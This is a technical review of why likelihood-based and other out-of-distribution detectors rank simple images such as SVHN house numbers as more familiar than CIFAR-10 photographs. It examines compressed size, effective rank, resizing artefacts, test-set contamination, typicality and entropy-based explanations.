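An SVHN house number gets a higher outlier score than a CIFAR-10 photograph in about one random pair in five. With the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the detector rejects 0.8% of the house numbers, whereas random scores would reject 5%. The AUROC for SVHN is below 0.5 whatever the training set. The CIFAR-10 detector appears excellent when tested against LSUN and TinyImageNet, so a benchmark containing only those two datasets would not have revealed the problem.

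Choi and Chung ran two of the dataset pairs in both directions, which shows how much the training data affect the scores. When RND trains on CIFAR-10, a TinyImageNet picture scores higher than a CIFAR-10 picture in 92% of random pairs. When it trains on TinyImageNet, the figure is still 82%, although training on a dataset should make its pictures more familiar and so lower their scores. Training had a larger effect for LSUN, where the figure fell from 94% to 57%, but the detector trained on LSUN still tended to give CIFAR-10 pictures lower scores.

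GPND, the detector based on an autoencoder, gives results very similar to RND's. Its AUROC is 0.230 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.941 for CIFAR-10 against LSUN. On nine of the twelve pairs it is within 0.06 of RND. The three exceptions are the pairs with TinyImageNet as the training set, where GPND is about 0.18 higher. The two methods compute their scores in very different ways, so the agreement suggests that both scores largely follow something simple in the images.

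However, a fixed bias toward simple images does not explain every result in the table. RND trained on CelebA detects CIFAR-10 fairly well, at 0.743, and its ranking of SVHN is only mildly inverted.

### Likelihood and compressed size

Serrà and colleagues put many collections in order under a single model. They trained PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 and measured average bits per dimension on a dozen collections, two of them synthetic:

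| Collection | What it shows | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | A single random colour | 0.25 |
| Omniglot | Handwritten characters | 0.43 |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.55 |
| FashionMNIST | Clothing on black | 0.83 |
| SVHN | House numbers | 1.19 |
| CIFAR-10 (test) | Animals and vehicles | 2.21 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 kinds of object and animal | 2.27 |
| CelebA | Faces | 2.42 |
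| FaceScrub | Faces | 2.43 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 kinds of object and animal | 2.51 |
| TrafficSign | Road signs | 2.51 |
| Noise | Uniform random values | 8.22 |

The model assigns a higher likelihood to five collections than to its own test images, and none of the five contains an animal or a vehicle. CIFAR-100, the collection most like the training data, ranks just below CIFAR-10, but overall, collections of plainer images rank as more likely than collections of busier ones.

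Serrà and colleagues losslessly compressed each image and correlated the file size per pixel value with the log-likelihood. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was between −0.90 and −0.96, depending on the model and the compressor. For models trained on FashionMNIST, it was weaker, between −0.75 and −0.78.

The coefficients pool all the collections, including flat colours at one extreme and pure noise at the other. Points that far apart can produce a strong correlation almost on their own, just as the seven levels of blur could in the face experiment. A harder test is to use file size alone as a detector, with larger files counting as more novel, and compare it with the likelihood on one collection at a time. Serrà and colleagues report both, and these are the AUROC figures for Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and for PNG files:

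| OOD collection | Glow's likelihood | File size alone |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.077 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.483 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.548 |
| FaceScrub | 0.646 | 0.452 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.414 |
| TrafficSign | 0.609 | 0.356 |

On SVHN the two are almost the same, so file size accounts for the inversion very well. Serrà and colleagues conclude that file size would detect OOD images about as well as the likelihood does, but that is too strong for the lower half of the table. Road signs and both collections of faces usually compress to smaller files than CIFAR-10 photographs, yet Glow tends to give them a lower likelihood. Glow has evidently learned something about its training photographs that a general-purpose compressor lacks. This is enough to reverse the ranking where the file sizes are close, but not for SVHN, where they are far apart.

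A strong correlation between likelihood and file size is also not very surprising, because a likelihood model is itself a kind of compressor. If it gives an image the probability $P$, it can in principle encode that image in about $-\log_2 P$ bits. PNG and Glow both exploit the tendency of neighbouring pixels to be alike. Their agreement shows that the likelihood mostly measures this regularity, but it does not show that file size causes the likelihood to be high or low.

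*Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* provides newer evidence that avoids pooling different collections. A rectified flow turns noise into images along nearly straight paths, using a network $v$ that predicts the direction of travel. The paper's test mixes an image $x$ with random noise $\varepsilon_n$, averages the network's predictions over several draws of noise, and measures how far the result is from the image:

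$$T(x,t) = \Big\lVert x - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} v\big(t x + (1-t)\varepsilon_n,\, t\big) \Big\rVert^2 .$$

The correct direction for each draw is $x - \varepsilon_n$. The noise tends to cancel in the average, so good predictions average to roughly $x$ and leave a small error. On held-out images, the correlation between this error and compressed size was 0.83 within CIFAR-10, 0.88 within SVHN and 0.78 within TinyImageNet. On training images it was weaker (0.60, 0.85 and 0.53, respectively), as expected if the network had partly memorised them.

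These coefficients concern an error, not a likelihood. The paper also shows the held-out CIFAR-10 images with the highest and lowest likelihoods, along with their compressed sizes. The highest-ranked images are visibly simpler, but the extremes cannot show how strongly likelihood and simplicity are related across the whole set.

### Effective rank

Choi and Chung instead describe the weakness as a vulnerability to OOD data with a lower effective rank, a measure they take from Roy and Vetterli's *The Effective Rank* (2007). They present their blurred training images as a way to compensate for this vulnerability.

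The ordinary rank of an image channel is the number of its singular values that are not zero, so a pattern too faint to see counts as much as the strongest one. Effective rank gives faint patterns less weight. It divides each singular value by their sum, treats the results as probabilities, and raises two to the power of their entropy:

$$p_t = \frac{\sigma_t}{\sum_s \sigma_s}, \qquad H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t, \qquad r_{\text{eff}} = 2^{H}.$$

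The effective rank of a 32 × 32 channel ranges from 1, when the channel has a single pattern, to 32, when it has 32 equally strong patterns. For a colour image, Choi and Chung average the effective ranks of the three channels.

The channel with singular values 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1 makes an easy example. The values add up to 16, so the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16, and the entropy is

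$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{4}(2) + \tfrac{1}{8}(3) + \tfrac{1}{16}(4) + \tfrac{1}{16}(4) = 1.875 \text{ bits}.$$

The effective rank is $2^{1.875} \approx 3.67$. After SVD blurring removes the last two patterns, the probabilities are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, the entropy is about 1.38 bits and the effective rank is about 2.60. The removed patterns held only 2.3% of the squared energy, but the effective rank fell by 29%. Effective rank is a natural measure of what blurring removes because it is sensitive to faint detail.

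Effective rank can also be badly misleading. Vertical stripes one pixel wide have an effective rank of 1, the same as a blank wall, despite their high frequency. A thin white diagonal line on black has an effective rank of 32, yet a short description can reproduce the picture because each row is the previous one shifted by a pixel.

Swapping black and white in that picture cuts its effective rank by two thirds, to about 11.1. The largest singular value is now 31 times as large as each of the other 31, which gives an entropy of about 3.48 bits. The negative has the same edges and contrast as the original and much the same file size, so the measure depends on overall brightness as well as on detail.

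### Testing four statistics against the same results

Contrast distinguishes effective rank from the other candidates. If pixel values are measured from middle grey, halving the contrast halves every singular value, but the factor cancels in $p_t$ and the effective rank does not change. Nalisnick and colleagues found that moving pixel values towards grey raised the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images under Glow. Effective rank cannot explain that rise because it stays constant, but compressed size can, since pixel values spread over half as many levels need up to about one bit less each.

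(With values measured from black, as image files store them, the result is different. Graying then adds a flat pattern to the image, and the effective rank of the white diagonal line falls from 32 to about 17.6 when its contrast is halved. Anyone who reports an effective rank needs to say where zero lies.)

Pixel variance can mean the variance of a given pixel position across a whole collection or the variance among pixels within an image. Nalisnick and colleagues used the first to explain the SVHN result, but Serrà and colleagues' synthetic collections are hard to explain this way. In both the flat colours and the noise, each pixel is equally likely to take any of 256 values, so its standard deviation across either collection is 73.9. PixelCNN++ nonetheless gives the flat colours a far higher likelihood. The two collections differ in whether the pixels within an image vary together.

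The other meaning is the variance within a single image, or its contrast. This distinguishes flat colours from noise but does not explain the scores for handwriting. Omniglot and MNIST consist of light strokes on black, and brightness changes by almost its full range at the edges of the strokes. Both have strong contrast and strong high frequencies, yet they are among the most likely collections in the table. They compress well because most of each picture is empty.

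The comparisons line up as follows:

| Comparison | Likelihood | Compressed size | Effective rank | High frequencies | Contrast within the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat colours instead of noise | Much higher | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Handwriting instead of CIFAR-10 photographs | Higher | Fits | Not measured | Probably fails | Probably fails |
| A photograph with its contrast lowered | Higher | Fits | Fails if values are centred on grey | Fits | Fits |
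| Faces or road signs instead of CIFAR-10 photographs | Lower | Fails | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

Of the four statistics, compressed size has the best evidence for tracking likelihood. It is the only one supported by measured correlations, and it fails only where the likelihood seems to reflect something the model actually learned about the training data. The four statistics usually rise and fall together among ordinary photographs, so a study that measured only one would probably find that it fits well.

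For RND, however, none of these studies correlates the scores with any of the four statistics, and truncation changes several of them at once. Choi and Chung use effective rank to choose how strongly to blur the training images, which does not require effective rank to cause the change in RND's scores. They report no experiment that changes effective rank while holding the other statistics fixed.

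The comparison between CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet suggests that compressed size may not fully explain RND scores. In Serrà and colleagues' data, a TinyImageNet picture has a larger PNG file than a CIFAR-10 picture in only 55% of random pairs. In Choi and Chung's experiment, the TinyImageNet picture has the higher RND score in 92% or 82% of pairs, depending on the training set. But the two groups prepared their images separately, so their TinyImageNet pictures may have differed.

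### Artefacts from resizing

Shrinking an image properly means averaging neighbouring pixels before discarding any. A routine that skips the averaging turns fine texture into coarse, jagged noise.

Suppose a row of pixels repeats the values 100, 100, 130 four times. Averaging adjacent pairs gives 100, 115, 115, 100, 115, 115, in which the largest jump is 15. Keeping every second pixel gives 100, 130, 100, 100, 130, 100, with jumps of 30. The squared differences between neighbours add up to 675 in the first case and 3,600 in the second, so the second row is more than five times as rough by this measure, even though both come from the same original row.

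Tack and colleagues found a fault of this general kind in two of the most popular test sets for detectors trained on CIFAR-10. The sets were 32 × 32 versions of LSUN and ImageNet, released by Liang, Li and Srikant with a 2018 paper on OOD detection. Tack and colleagues saw artificial noise in the pictures and traced it to broken image operations. They then built a detector with no neural network in it, based on the total squared difference between neighbouring pixels:

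$$\mathrm{TV}(x) = \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{neighbours}} (x_i - x_j)^2, \qquad s(x) = \Big|\,\mathrm{TV}(x) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{TV}(x_m)\Big| .$$

The score $s(x)$ is the distance between the image's roughness and the average roughness of the $M$ training images, so it flags images that are too rough or too smooth. It detected the faulty LSUN and ImageNet sets surprisingly well, but not new versions that Tack and colleagues made with a standard resizing routine.

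Learned detectors also did worse on the new versions. CSI, Tack and colleagues' own method, trains a network to tell photographs from rotated copies. Its AUROC fell from 0.975 to 0.903 on LSUN and from 0.976 to 0.933 on ImageNet. Three other detectors trained without class labels lost 0.10 to 0.12 on LSUN and 0.07 to 0.09 on ImageNet. An ordinary classifier, with its confidence as the score, lost only 0.03 on LSUN and 0.01 on ImageNet.

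The new sets also contain different photographs, so the drops do not measure the resizing fault alone. Tack and colleagues drew the ImageNet pictures from a 30-category subset and left out four categories that overlap with CIFAR-10. This before-and-after comparison included neither RND nor a likelihood model.

Nothing suggests that Choi and Chung used the faulty files. They resized the images themselves but do not name the method, whereas Serrà and colleagues name bilinear interpolation. If rough pictures raise the RND score, a fault in the resizing could produce both of the TinyImageNet results. A detector trained on CIFAR-10 would easily flag TinyImageNet pictures with jagged noise, and one trained on TinyImageNet would score the smoother CIFAR-10 pictures as familiar. The same kind of fault could also have affected the LSUN result of 0.941 and the modest gap that Nalisnick and colleagues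 found between ImageNet and CIFAR-10, since they too used ImageNet pictures at 32 × 32.

The inversion between SVHN and CIFAR-10 is much less likely to be an artifact of resizing, because both datasets come at 32 × 32 and didn't have to be shrunk for these experiments. Tack and colleagues' roughness score separates the pair fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.859, so simple pixel differences contain enough information to tell house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs. The likelihood fails because it gives unusually smooth images higher scores, as if they were more familiar.

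### Familiar objects in the test sets

A test set can also mislead if its images contain objects from the training categories. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked for such objects in 400 random images from each of several test sets used with ImageNet-1K, the standard version of ImageNet with 1,000 categories. They found them in 59.5% of the images from Places, a widely used set of scenes, and in 57.0% of those from Species, a set of animals, plants and fungi. The figure was only 2.5% for a set of plants from the iNaturalist project. Some of the overlap came from test categories that were too close to training categories, such as "hayfield" and "hay", and some came from objects in the background.

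Contamination limits the AUROC that even a perfect judge of content could achieve. If a fraction $c$ of the supposed OOD images are really familiar, and the detector ranks those no differently from in-distribution images, then

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \frac{c}{2}.$$

For Places, the limit would be about 0.70. Such contamination pulls the AUROC towards 0.5 but not below it, so it cannot explain values of 0.211 or 0.184. It does make RND's 0.923 for CIFAR-10 against TinyImageNet look suspicious. Serrà and colleagues note that the two datasets share some kinds of animal and vehicle. A detector that judged only by subject could reach 0.923 only if at most about 15% of the TinyImageNet images showed CIFAR-10's subjects.

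Bitterwolf and colleagues built a cleaner test set, NINCO, with 5,879 images in 64 categories, and checked each image by hand for familiar objects. They added simple synthetic images that mimic problems such as camera failure. Many detectors did poorly on the synthetic images, particularly those that did well on natural photographs.

*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a larger set with the same purpose, ImageNet-OOD, which has 31,807 images from 637 categories. It also describes two collections that could be used to control for resizing. ImageNet-10 has high-resolution photographs in categories modeled on those of CIFAR-10, and ImageNet-20 has 20 categories similar to those in ImageNet-10. Since both come from ImageNet, an experimenter could shrink them with the same routine, train RND on each in turn, and compare the scores with file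 size, contrast and effective rank. If the same collection looked more familiar to the detector regardless of which one it had trained on, a difference in resizing could not be the reason.

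## Why probability models give smooth images a higher density

A likelihood model can give a blurred photograph a higher density than the sharp original even when the model matches the true distribution of images exactly. A Gaussian model of images illustrates this. Real photographs don't follow a Gaussian distribution, but the same arithmetic explains much of what happens in larger models.

### Blurring under a Gaussian model

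Suppose that each cosine-transform coefficient $c_i$ of an image varies across photographs around zero with variance $v_i$, independently of the others. Coarse patterns have large variances and fine ones have small variances. The log-density of an image is then

$$\log p(x) = -\sum_i \left( \frac{c_i^2}{2v_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi v_i \right).$$

Setting one coefficient $c$ with variance $v$ to zero raises the log-density by $c^2/(2v)$. Since $c^2$ averages $v$, the average rise is half a nat (about 0.72 bits). This average doesn't depend on $v$, so removing a ripple too faint to see raises the density as much, on average, as removing a pattern that spans the whole picture.

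A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 coefficients. A blur that removes the finer half of them raises the log-density by 768 nats on average, or 0.36 bits per dimension. The rise varies little, with a standard deviation of 28 nats.

The blurred copy almost always has a higher density than other sharp photographs too. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, 2021) gives a bound for such comparisons. If the difference between the log-densities of two random images has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the image with the higher expected log-density has the higher density with probability at least $1-\sigma^2/\mu^2$. Here $\mu$ is 768 and $\sigma^2$ is 2,304, so a random blurred image has a higher density than a random sharp one with probability at least 255/256. The detector's AUROC would therefore be at most 0.004, and more training could not improve it because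 the detector's density is already correct.

Ordinary blur weakens coefficients without deleting them. Multiplying a coefficient by $a$ raises the log-density by $(1-a^2)/2$ nats on average, so halving it gives three quarters of the rise that deleting it would. Added noise lowers the log-density, and the drop has no limit. Noise of variance $w$ lowers it by $w/(2v)$ nats per coefficient on average, where $v$ is the coefficient's original variance. The drop is half a nat when the two variances are equal and five nats when the noise variance is ten times as large.

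Lower contrast also raises the density, but in this model it does not fully explain the effect of blurring. Suppose the blur removes the finer half of the coefficients, which holds 4% of an image's variance. Stretching the blurred copy back to its original contrast lowers the log-density by 32 nats, leaving a net rise of 736. If the blur had instead removed the coarser half, which holds 96% of the variance, restoring the contrast would lower the log-density by more than 18,000 nats. At equal contrast, the model therefore gives smooth images a much higher density, because it allows larger values in coarse coefficients than in fine ones.

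The average gain of half a nat shrinks for extremely faint ripples, because Nalisnick and colleagues added noise to their images during training, which keeps the variances above a minimum. If the photograph contributes a variance of $v$ to a coefficient and the noise contributes $w$, removing the photograph's share raises the log-density by only $v/(2(v+w))$ on average. This is close to zero when $v$ is much smaller than $w$.

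### Density, volume and the typical set

A density is probability per unit of volume, so how often a kind of image occurs depends on the volume available to it as well as on its density. Dividing each coefficient by its standard deviation turns the Gaussian model into a standard one, with a variance of 1 in each of $d = 3072$ directions. The density is highest at the origin, which is the average image. Yet nearly all samples lie about $\sqrt{d} \approx 55.4$ from it. Osada and colleagues quote the bound

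$$P\left(\sqrt{d(1-\epsilon)} < \|z\| < \sqrt{d(1+\epsilon)}\right) \ge 1 - 2e^{-d\epsilon^2/8}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, fewer than one sample in two million falls outside the range from 49.6 to 60.7.

Removing half the coefficients moves an image from a radius of about 55.4 to about 39.2. The density there is higher by a factor of $e^{768}$, but the volume is smaller by a factor of $2^{1536}$, or about $e^{1065}$. The probability that a sample lands near that radius is therefore lower by a factor of about $e^{297}$. Sampling from the model would in practice never produce such an image, even though its density is far higher than that of any image the model does produce.

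The typical set is the region where samples actually fall. For a single input, it consists of the points whose log-density is close to the average over samples:

$$\left| \log p(x) + H \right| \le \epsilon, \qquad H = -\mathbb{E}[\log p(X)].$$

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) turned this into a test that rejects inputs whose likelihood is either too high or too low. *SCOPED* (2025) applies the same idea to single images in diffusion models.

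A review by appliedAI TransferLab notes that a small ball around the centre of the Gaussian is more probable than any ball of the same size on the shell. Most samples still land on the shell because it has room for vastly more such balls. Calling the centre anomalous means grouping points by their distance from it, and the density does not require that grouping.

High density is also a poor guide to the quality of a model's own samples. In *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2025), researchers generated 12,000 images with an ImageNet diffusion model and kept the 10,000 with the highest likelihood. On three quality measures, these images scored about the same as a random selection or worse. The images with the highest likelihood were simple and had clean backgrounds.

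### Pixel variance and the graying test

Nalisnick and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for trained networks by approximating the log-density with a quadratic. They expanded it to second order around a point $x_0$ and assumed that the training distribution $p^*$ and another distribution $q$ both have $x_0$ as their mean. The gap in average log-likelihood is then

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Tr}\left\{\nabla^2_{x_0} \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\right\},$$

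where $\Sigma_q$ and $\Sigma_{p^*}$ are the covariance matrices of the pixels. If the density curves downwards around $x_0$, the distribution with less variance gets the higher average.

For CV-Glow, the constant-volume version of Glow, they reduced the right-hand side to

$$-\frac{1}{2\sigma_\psi^2}\sum_c \alpha_c^2 \sum_{h,w}\left(\sigma^2_{q,h,w,c} - \sigma^2_{p^*,h,w,c}\right).$$

Here $\sigma_\psi^2$ is the variance of the latent Gaussian, $\sigma^2_{q,h,w,c}$ is the variance, across the collection $q$, of the pixel at row $h$ and column $w$ of channel $c$, and $\alpha_c$ depends on the network's weights. With pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1, the summed variances in the three channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN, and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. SVHN's smaller variance in every channel raises its density relative to CIFAR-10's, and the weights enter only as squares,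 so the formula predicts the inversion whatever the network has learned. This would explain why neither longer training nor averaging five models helped. Nalisnick and colleagues write that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance.

The formula also explains why grayed images have a higher likelihood, since graying lowers their pixel variance. Shrinking the latent codes towards zero had the same effect. In the Gaussian illustration, halving the contrast would raise the likelihood by 0.54 bits per dimension. In the extreme case of images with one constant value, ordinary Glow trained on CIFAR-10 used only 0.589 bits per dimension, compared with 3.464 for real test photographs.

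Nalisnick and colleagues call the expansion crude. It is accurate only near the mean image, and real photographs lie far from it. The final formula also contains nothing from the coupling networks, which capture much of how pixels depend on one another, so it holds for any weights but cannot distinguish flat colours from random static.

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, note that the expansion amounts to treating the model as a single Gaussian. A collection with several kinds of image is more like a mixture, with a separate peak for each kind. An image then has a high density only if it is close to one of the peaks, and being close to the overall average is not enough.

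### Where a flow places simple images

Osada and colleagues offer a hypothesis about where a normalizing flow places the latent point $z$ of an image $x$. Let $C(x)$ be the image's compressed size per pixel value, and let $L$ limit how much the map can stretch distances in a small region around $z$. They propose that

$$\frac{\epsilon^2}{L^2}\left(1 - P(B_z)\right) \le C_1 e^{C(x)},$$

where $P(B_z)$ is the probability of the ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $z$ and $C_1$ is a constant. For a simple image the right-hand side is small. Either the ball must then hold a lot of probability, which they interpret as $z$ lying near the dense centre of the latent Gaussian, or $L$ must be large, which allows the volume term to be large. Both would raise the likelihood.

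They derived a version of the inequality for locally Gaussian images. For other images they relied on an experiment with Glow, sampling latent points around the code of a source image and decoding them. The decoded pictures differed more from the source when the source was complex, and the squared difference grew in proportion to $e^{C(x)}$.

The inequality is weak evidence that simpler images have latent points nearer the origin. In 3,072 dimensions, a small ball holds almost no probability even when centred on the densest point, so a simple image could satisfy the inequality through a larger $L$ alone. The paper's direct measurement on five architectures is better evidence, because the latent points of photographs moved inwards as the photographs became simpler.

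The hypothesis also contradicts earlier ideas about the volume term. Ahmadian and Lindsten speculated in 2021 that complex images have the larger volume, but Osada and colleagues found that the volume rises as complexity falls. Nalisnick and colleagues at first suspected that the volume term caused the SVHN inversion. In ordinary Glow, SVHN's latent density was slightly lower than CIFAR-10's, which is the correct order for a detector, but the volume term was large enough to give SVHN the higher total density. The inversion still occurred in Glow with constant volume, so the volume term is not necessary for it.

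The two sets of results are compatible if unfamiliarity and simplicity have opposite effects. Osada and colleagues suggest that a flow moves unfamiliar images outwards from the shell and that simplicity moves them back in. If the two effects cancel for SVHN, that would explain why its latent points also lie about 55.4 from the origin, the radius expected for CIFAR-10. This cancellation is an interpretation, because nobody has measured how far out SVHN images would lie without the effect of simplicity.

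The coincidence defeats a typicality test that scores an image by $\big|\,\|z\|-\sqrt{d}\,\big|$. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, Osada and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.479 for SVHN, about the same as guessing. The results for random noise averaged into blocks show how an image can cross the shell as it becomes simpler:

| Block side in pixels | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
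| AUROC of the typicality test | 1.000 | 0.573 | 0.369 | 0.917 | 0.964 | 1.000 |

The test rejects pure static because it lies far outside the shell, and flat colour because it lies inside. It accepts noise in 4 × 4 blocks, which tends to lie even closer to the expected radius than real photographs do.

Blurring can make a typicality test accept an unfamiliar photograph. Suppose that, in the Gaussian illustration, an unfamiliar image has twice the usual variance in every coefficient, which puts it at a radius of about 78.4. Removing the finer half of the coefficients reduces the radius to $\sqrt{1536 \times 2} \approx 55.4$, the radius expected of a familiar image. The test would then accept the blurred copy, even though it would reject a blurred copy of a familiar photograph.

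A single radius is a very coarse summary of 3,072 numbers. In that example, half the latent coordinates are zero and the other half vary too much, so a test of their whole distribution would easily detect the image. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) applies a goodness-of-fit test of this kind to the latent noise.

Typicality tests based on the likelihood itself have a related weakness, which Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out: very different data can have the same average likelihood as the training set. Blur makes such matches more likely, because a busy photograph that loses some detail may end up with the likelihood of an ordinary one. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* reports that results on the same pair of datasets varied drastically between models. Some newer models do better. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical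 Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) applied the test to one image at a time and reports significant gains in detecting SVHN and two kinds of constant image.

### Short codes and high probability

A coding argument reaches the same result without continuous densities. A likelihood model is also a compressor that encodes an image $x$ in about $-\log_2 P(x)$ bits, so more probable images have shorter codes. *The KoLMogorov Test* (2025) describes the standard technique, arithmetic coding, which turns an autoregressive model's successive predictions into a file of nearly this length. Training for high likelihood is therefore the same task as training for good compression.

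Coin tosses show why the outcome with the shortest code need not be typical. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time, and each tail represents a piece of detail. A run of 100 heads has a code of about 15 bits, while a sequence with 10 tails needs about 47. The run of heads is the most probable single sequence, but it occurs only about once in 38,000 sets of 100 tosses. Sequences with exactly 10 tails make up 13% of sets because there are about 17 trillion of them.

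PixelCNN assigns true probabilities to whole-number pixel values, yet when trained on CIFAR-10 it also gives SVHN images higher probability than CIFAR-10 images. The paradox therefore does not come only from confusing density with probability. It arises whenever a test relies on the probability of one exact outcome.

Osada and colleagues cite Shannon's source coding theorem to support a general link between simple images and high likelihood. The theorem concerns average code lengths for data from the distribution the code was built for, so it does not guarantee that an image with a small PNG or JPEG2000 file also gets a short code from a model trained on CIFAR-10. The image gets a short code only to the extent that the model and the file format capture the same regularities.

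Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's main result makes the role of code length exact. For images drawn from any distribution $Q$ and scored by a model $P_\theta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\log p_\theta(Y)] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta) - H(Q).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how poorly the model fits the images, and it is the term a novelty detector should respond to. The entropy $H(Q)$ is the average code length under the best possible code for $Q$, and it does not depend on the training data. If $H(Q)$ is low enough, images from $Q$ score well even under a model that fits them poorly.

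Halving one coefficient in the Gaussian illustration raises the divergence from zero to 0.318 nats, because the changed images no longer match the model's distribution. But it also lowers the entropy by 0.693 nats. Since the entropy falls by more than the divergence rises, the average log-likelihood increases by 0.375 nats.

*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) examines the entropy term by changing the entropy of the inputs. In one setting, the experimenters know which inputs are OOD and raise the entropy of only those, to see whether they then receive lower likelihoods than in-distribution inputs. A better separation would fit the entropy account but would be weak evidence for it, since adding randomness to an image also lowers its likelihood under most of the other explanations.

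### Noise prediction in diffusion models

A diffusion model has no single step at which it assigns a density, but its training task, predicting the noise in a noisy image, leads to the same preference. Karczewski and colleagues relate the prediction errors to the likelihood, and for an ideal network the relation is

$$\log p(x) = \text{constant} - \tfrac{1}{2}\int \mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\varepsilon - \varepsilon\|^2 \, d\lambda,$$

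where $\varepsilon$ is the true noise, $\hat\varepsilon$ the prediction and $\lambda$ the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio. Smaller errors mean a higher likelihood.

To predict the noise, a diffusion model has to separate it from real detail in the image. This is easier on a patch of clear sky, where almost every fluctuation is noise, than on gravel, where a fluctuation could be either noise or texture. Goodier and Campbell (2023) give this explanation in *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* and argue that the effect matters most at low noise levels, where the noise is subtle.

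The Gaussian illustration makes the dependence on noise level precise. If a coefficient has variance $v$ and the noise has variance $s^2$, the best possible predictor has an average squared error of $v/(v+s^2)$ on ordinary images. On images where that coefficient is zero, the error is $v^2/(v+s^2)^2$. With $r = s^2/v$, the saving is

$$\frac{r}{(1+r)^2}.$$

The saving peaks at 0.25 when the noise and the missing detail have equal power, and falls to about 0.01 when one has a hundred times the power of the other. Fine detail has little power, so the saving from removing it comes mainly at low noise levels. Adding up the saving over all noise levels and multiplying by the formula's factor of one half gives half a nat, the same as the direct calculation.

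Goodier and Campbell measured the error at every noise level for two pairs of datasets. Their model trained on FashionMNIST had lower errors on the simpler MNIST digits at low noise, but lower errors on FashionMNIST at higher noise. This crossover fits the explanation well. Their CIFAR-10 model, however, had lower errors on SVHN than on CIFAR-10 at every noise level. SVHN's lack of fine detail can't explain all of that advantage, though its lower contrast may contribute at high noise.

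*On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models* (2025) compares the amount of information in an image's details with the amount in its subject. A little noise destroys the details, while a handwritten digit stays legible under much more noise. Yet the details account for a large share of the model's information. Knowing which of CIFAR-10's ten categories a picture belongs to provides at most $\ln 10$, or about 2.3 nats, which is less than five faint ripples carry in the Gaussian illustration.

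### Whether the score or the fitted model is at fault

Better training might solve the problem if the model gives blurred images a higher density than the originals because of errors in fitting, but it cannot if a perfect model would do the same.

In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) attribute the problem to using density as the anomaly score, because density depends on how the data are described. Suppose a factory cuts squares whose sides are uniformly distributed between 1 and 2 metres. All the squares have the same density when described by side length, but the smallest have twice the density of the largest when described by area. An invertible change of description can alter densities almost arbitrarily, so a low density alone does not make something an anomaly.

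Le Lan and Dinh conclude that a good detection method should give the same answer under any continuous invertible change in how the data are described. Reviewers for the ICLR conference rejected the paper over this principle, and the TransferLab review also considers it too strong. If arbitrary changes are allowed, no method that learns only from familiar data can recover which regions were sparse in the original description. Le Lan and Dinh's objection to density also does not apply to models of whole-number pixel values, because renaming outcomes does not change their probabilities. The objection shows that using density as a novelty score needs justification, but it does not explain why smooth images receive higher density.

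Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the problem to errors in the fitted model. They prove that no method can guarantee better-than-chance detection without some assumption about which out-of-distribution (OOD) data matter. They also dispute the idea that relevant OOD images lie in high-density regions of the *true* distribution. For example, a distribution of animal and vehicle images contains no close-ups of house numbers, so the true density of such close-ups should be essentially zero, and a model that gives them a high density has estimated it badly.

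Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that poor model fit may be part of the problem. If the two collections don't overlap and the model is perfect, the divergence in their formula is infinite and outweighs any difference in entropy, which doesn't happen with real models.

The concession matters more for house numbers than for blur. A slightly blurred photograph of a dog could easily belong to the true distribution of dog photographs, since real photographs are sometimes out of focus. The Gaussian argument applies directly to such images. Extreme blur leaves only a few patches of colour, so the true density may well be close to zero, and a high score is then more likely to be a model error.

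There is good evidence that such errors exist. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that flows learn local correlations between pixels and transformations that are not specific to the training images. Changing the design of the coupling layers made the flow rely more on the content of the images and improved detection. *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions* (2020) similarly concludes that raw likelihoods penalise unfamiliar content only if the model is trained with an additional loss. Osada and colleagues object that coupling layers cannot be the whole cause, because PixelCNN has the same weakness even though it lacks a flow's architecture.

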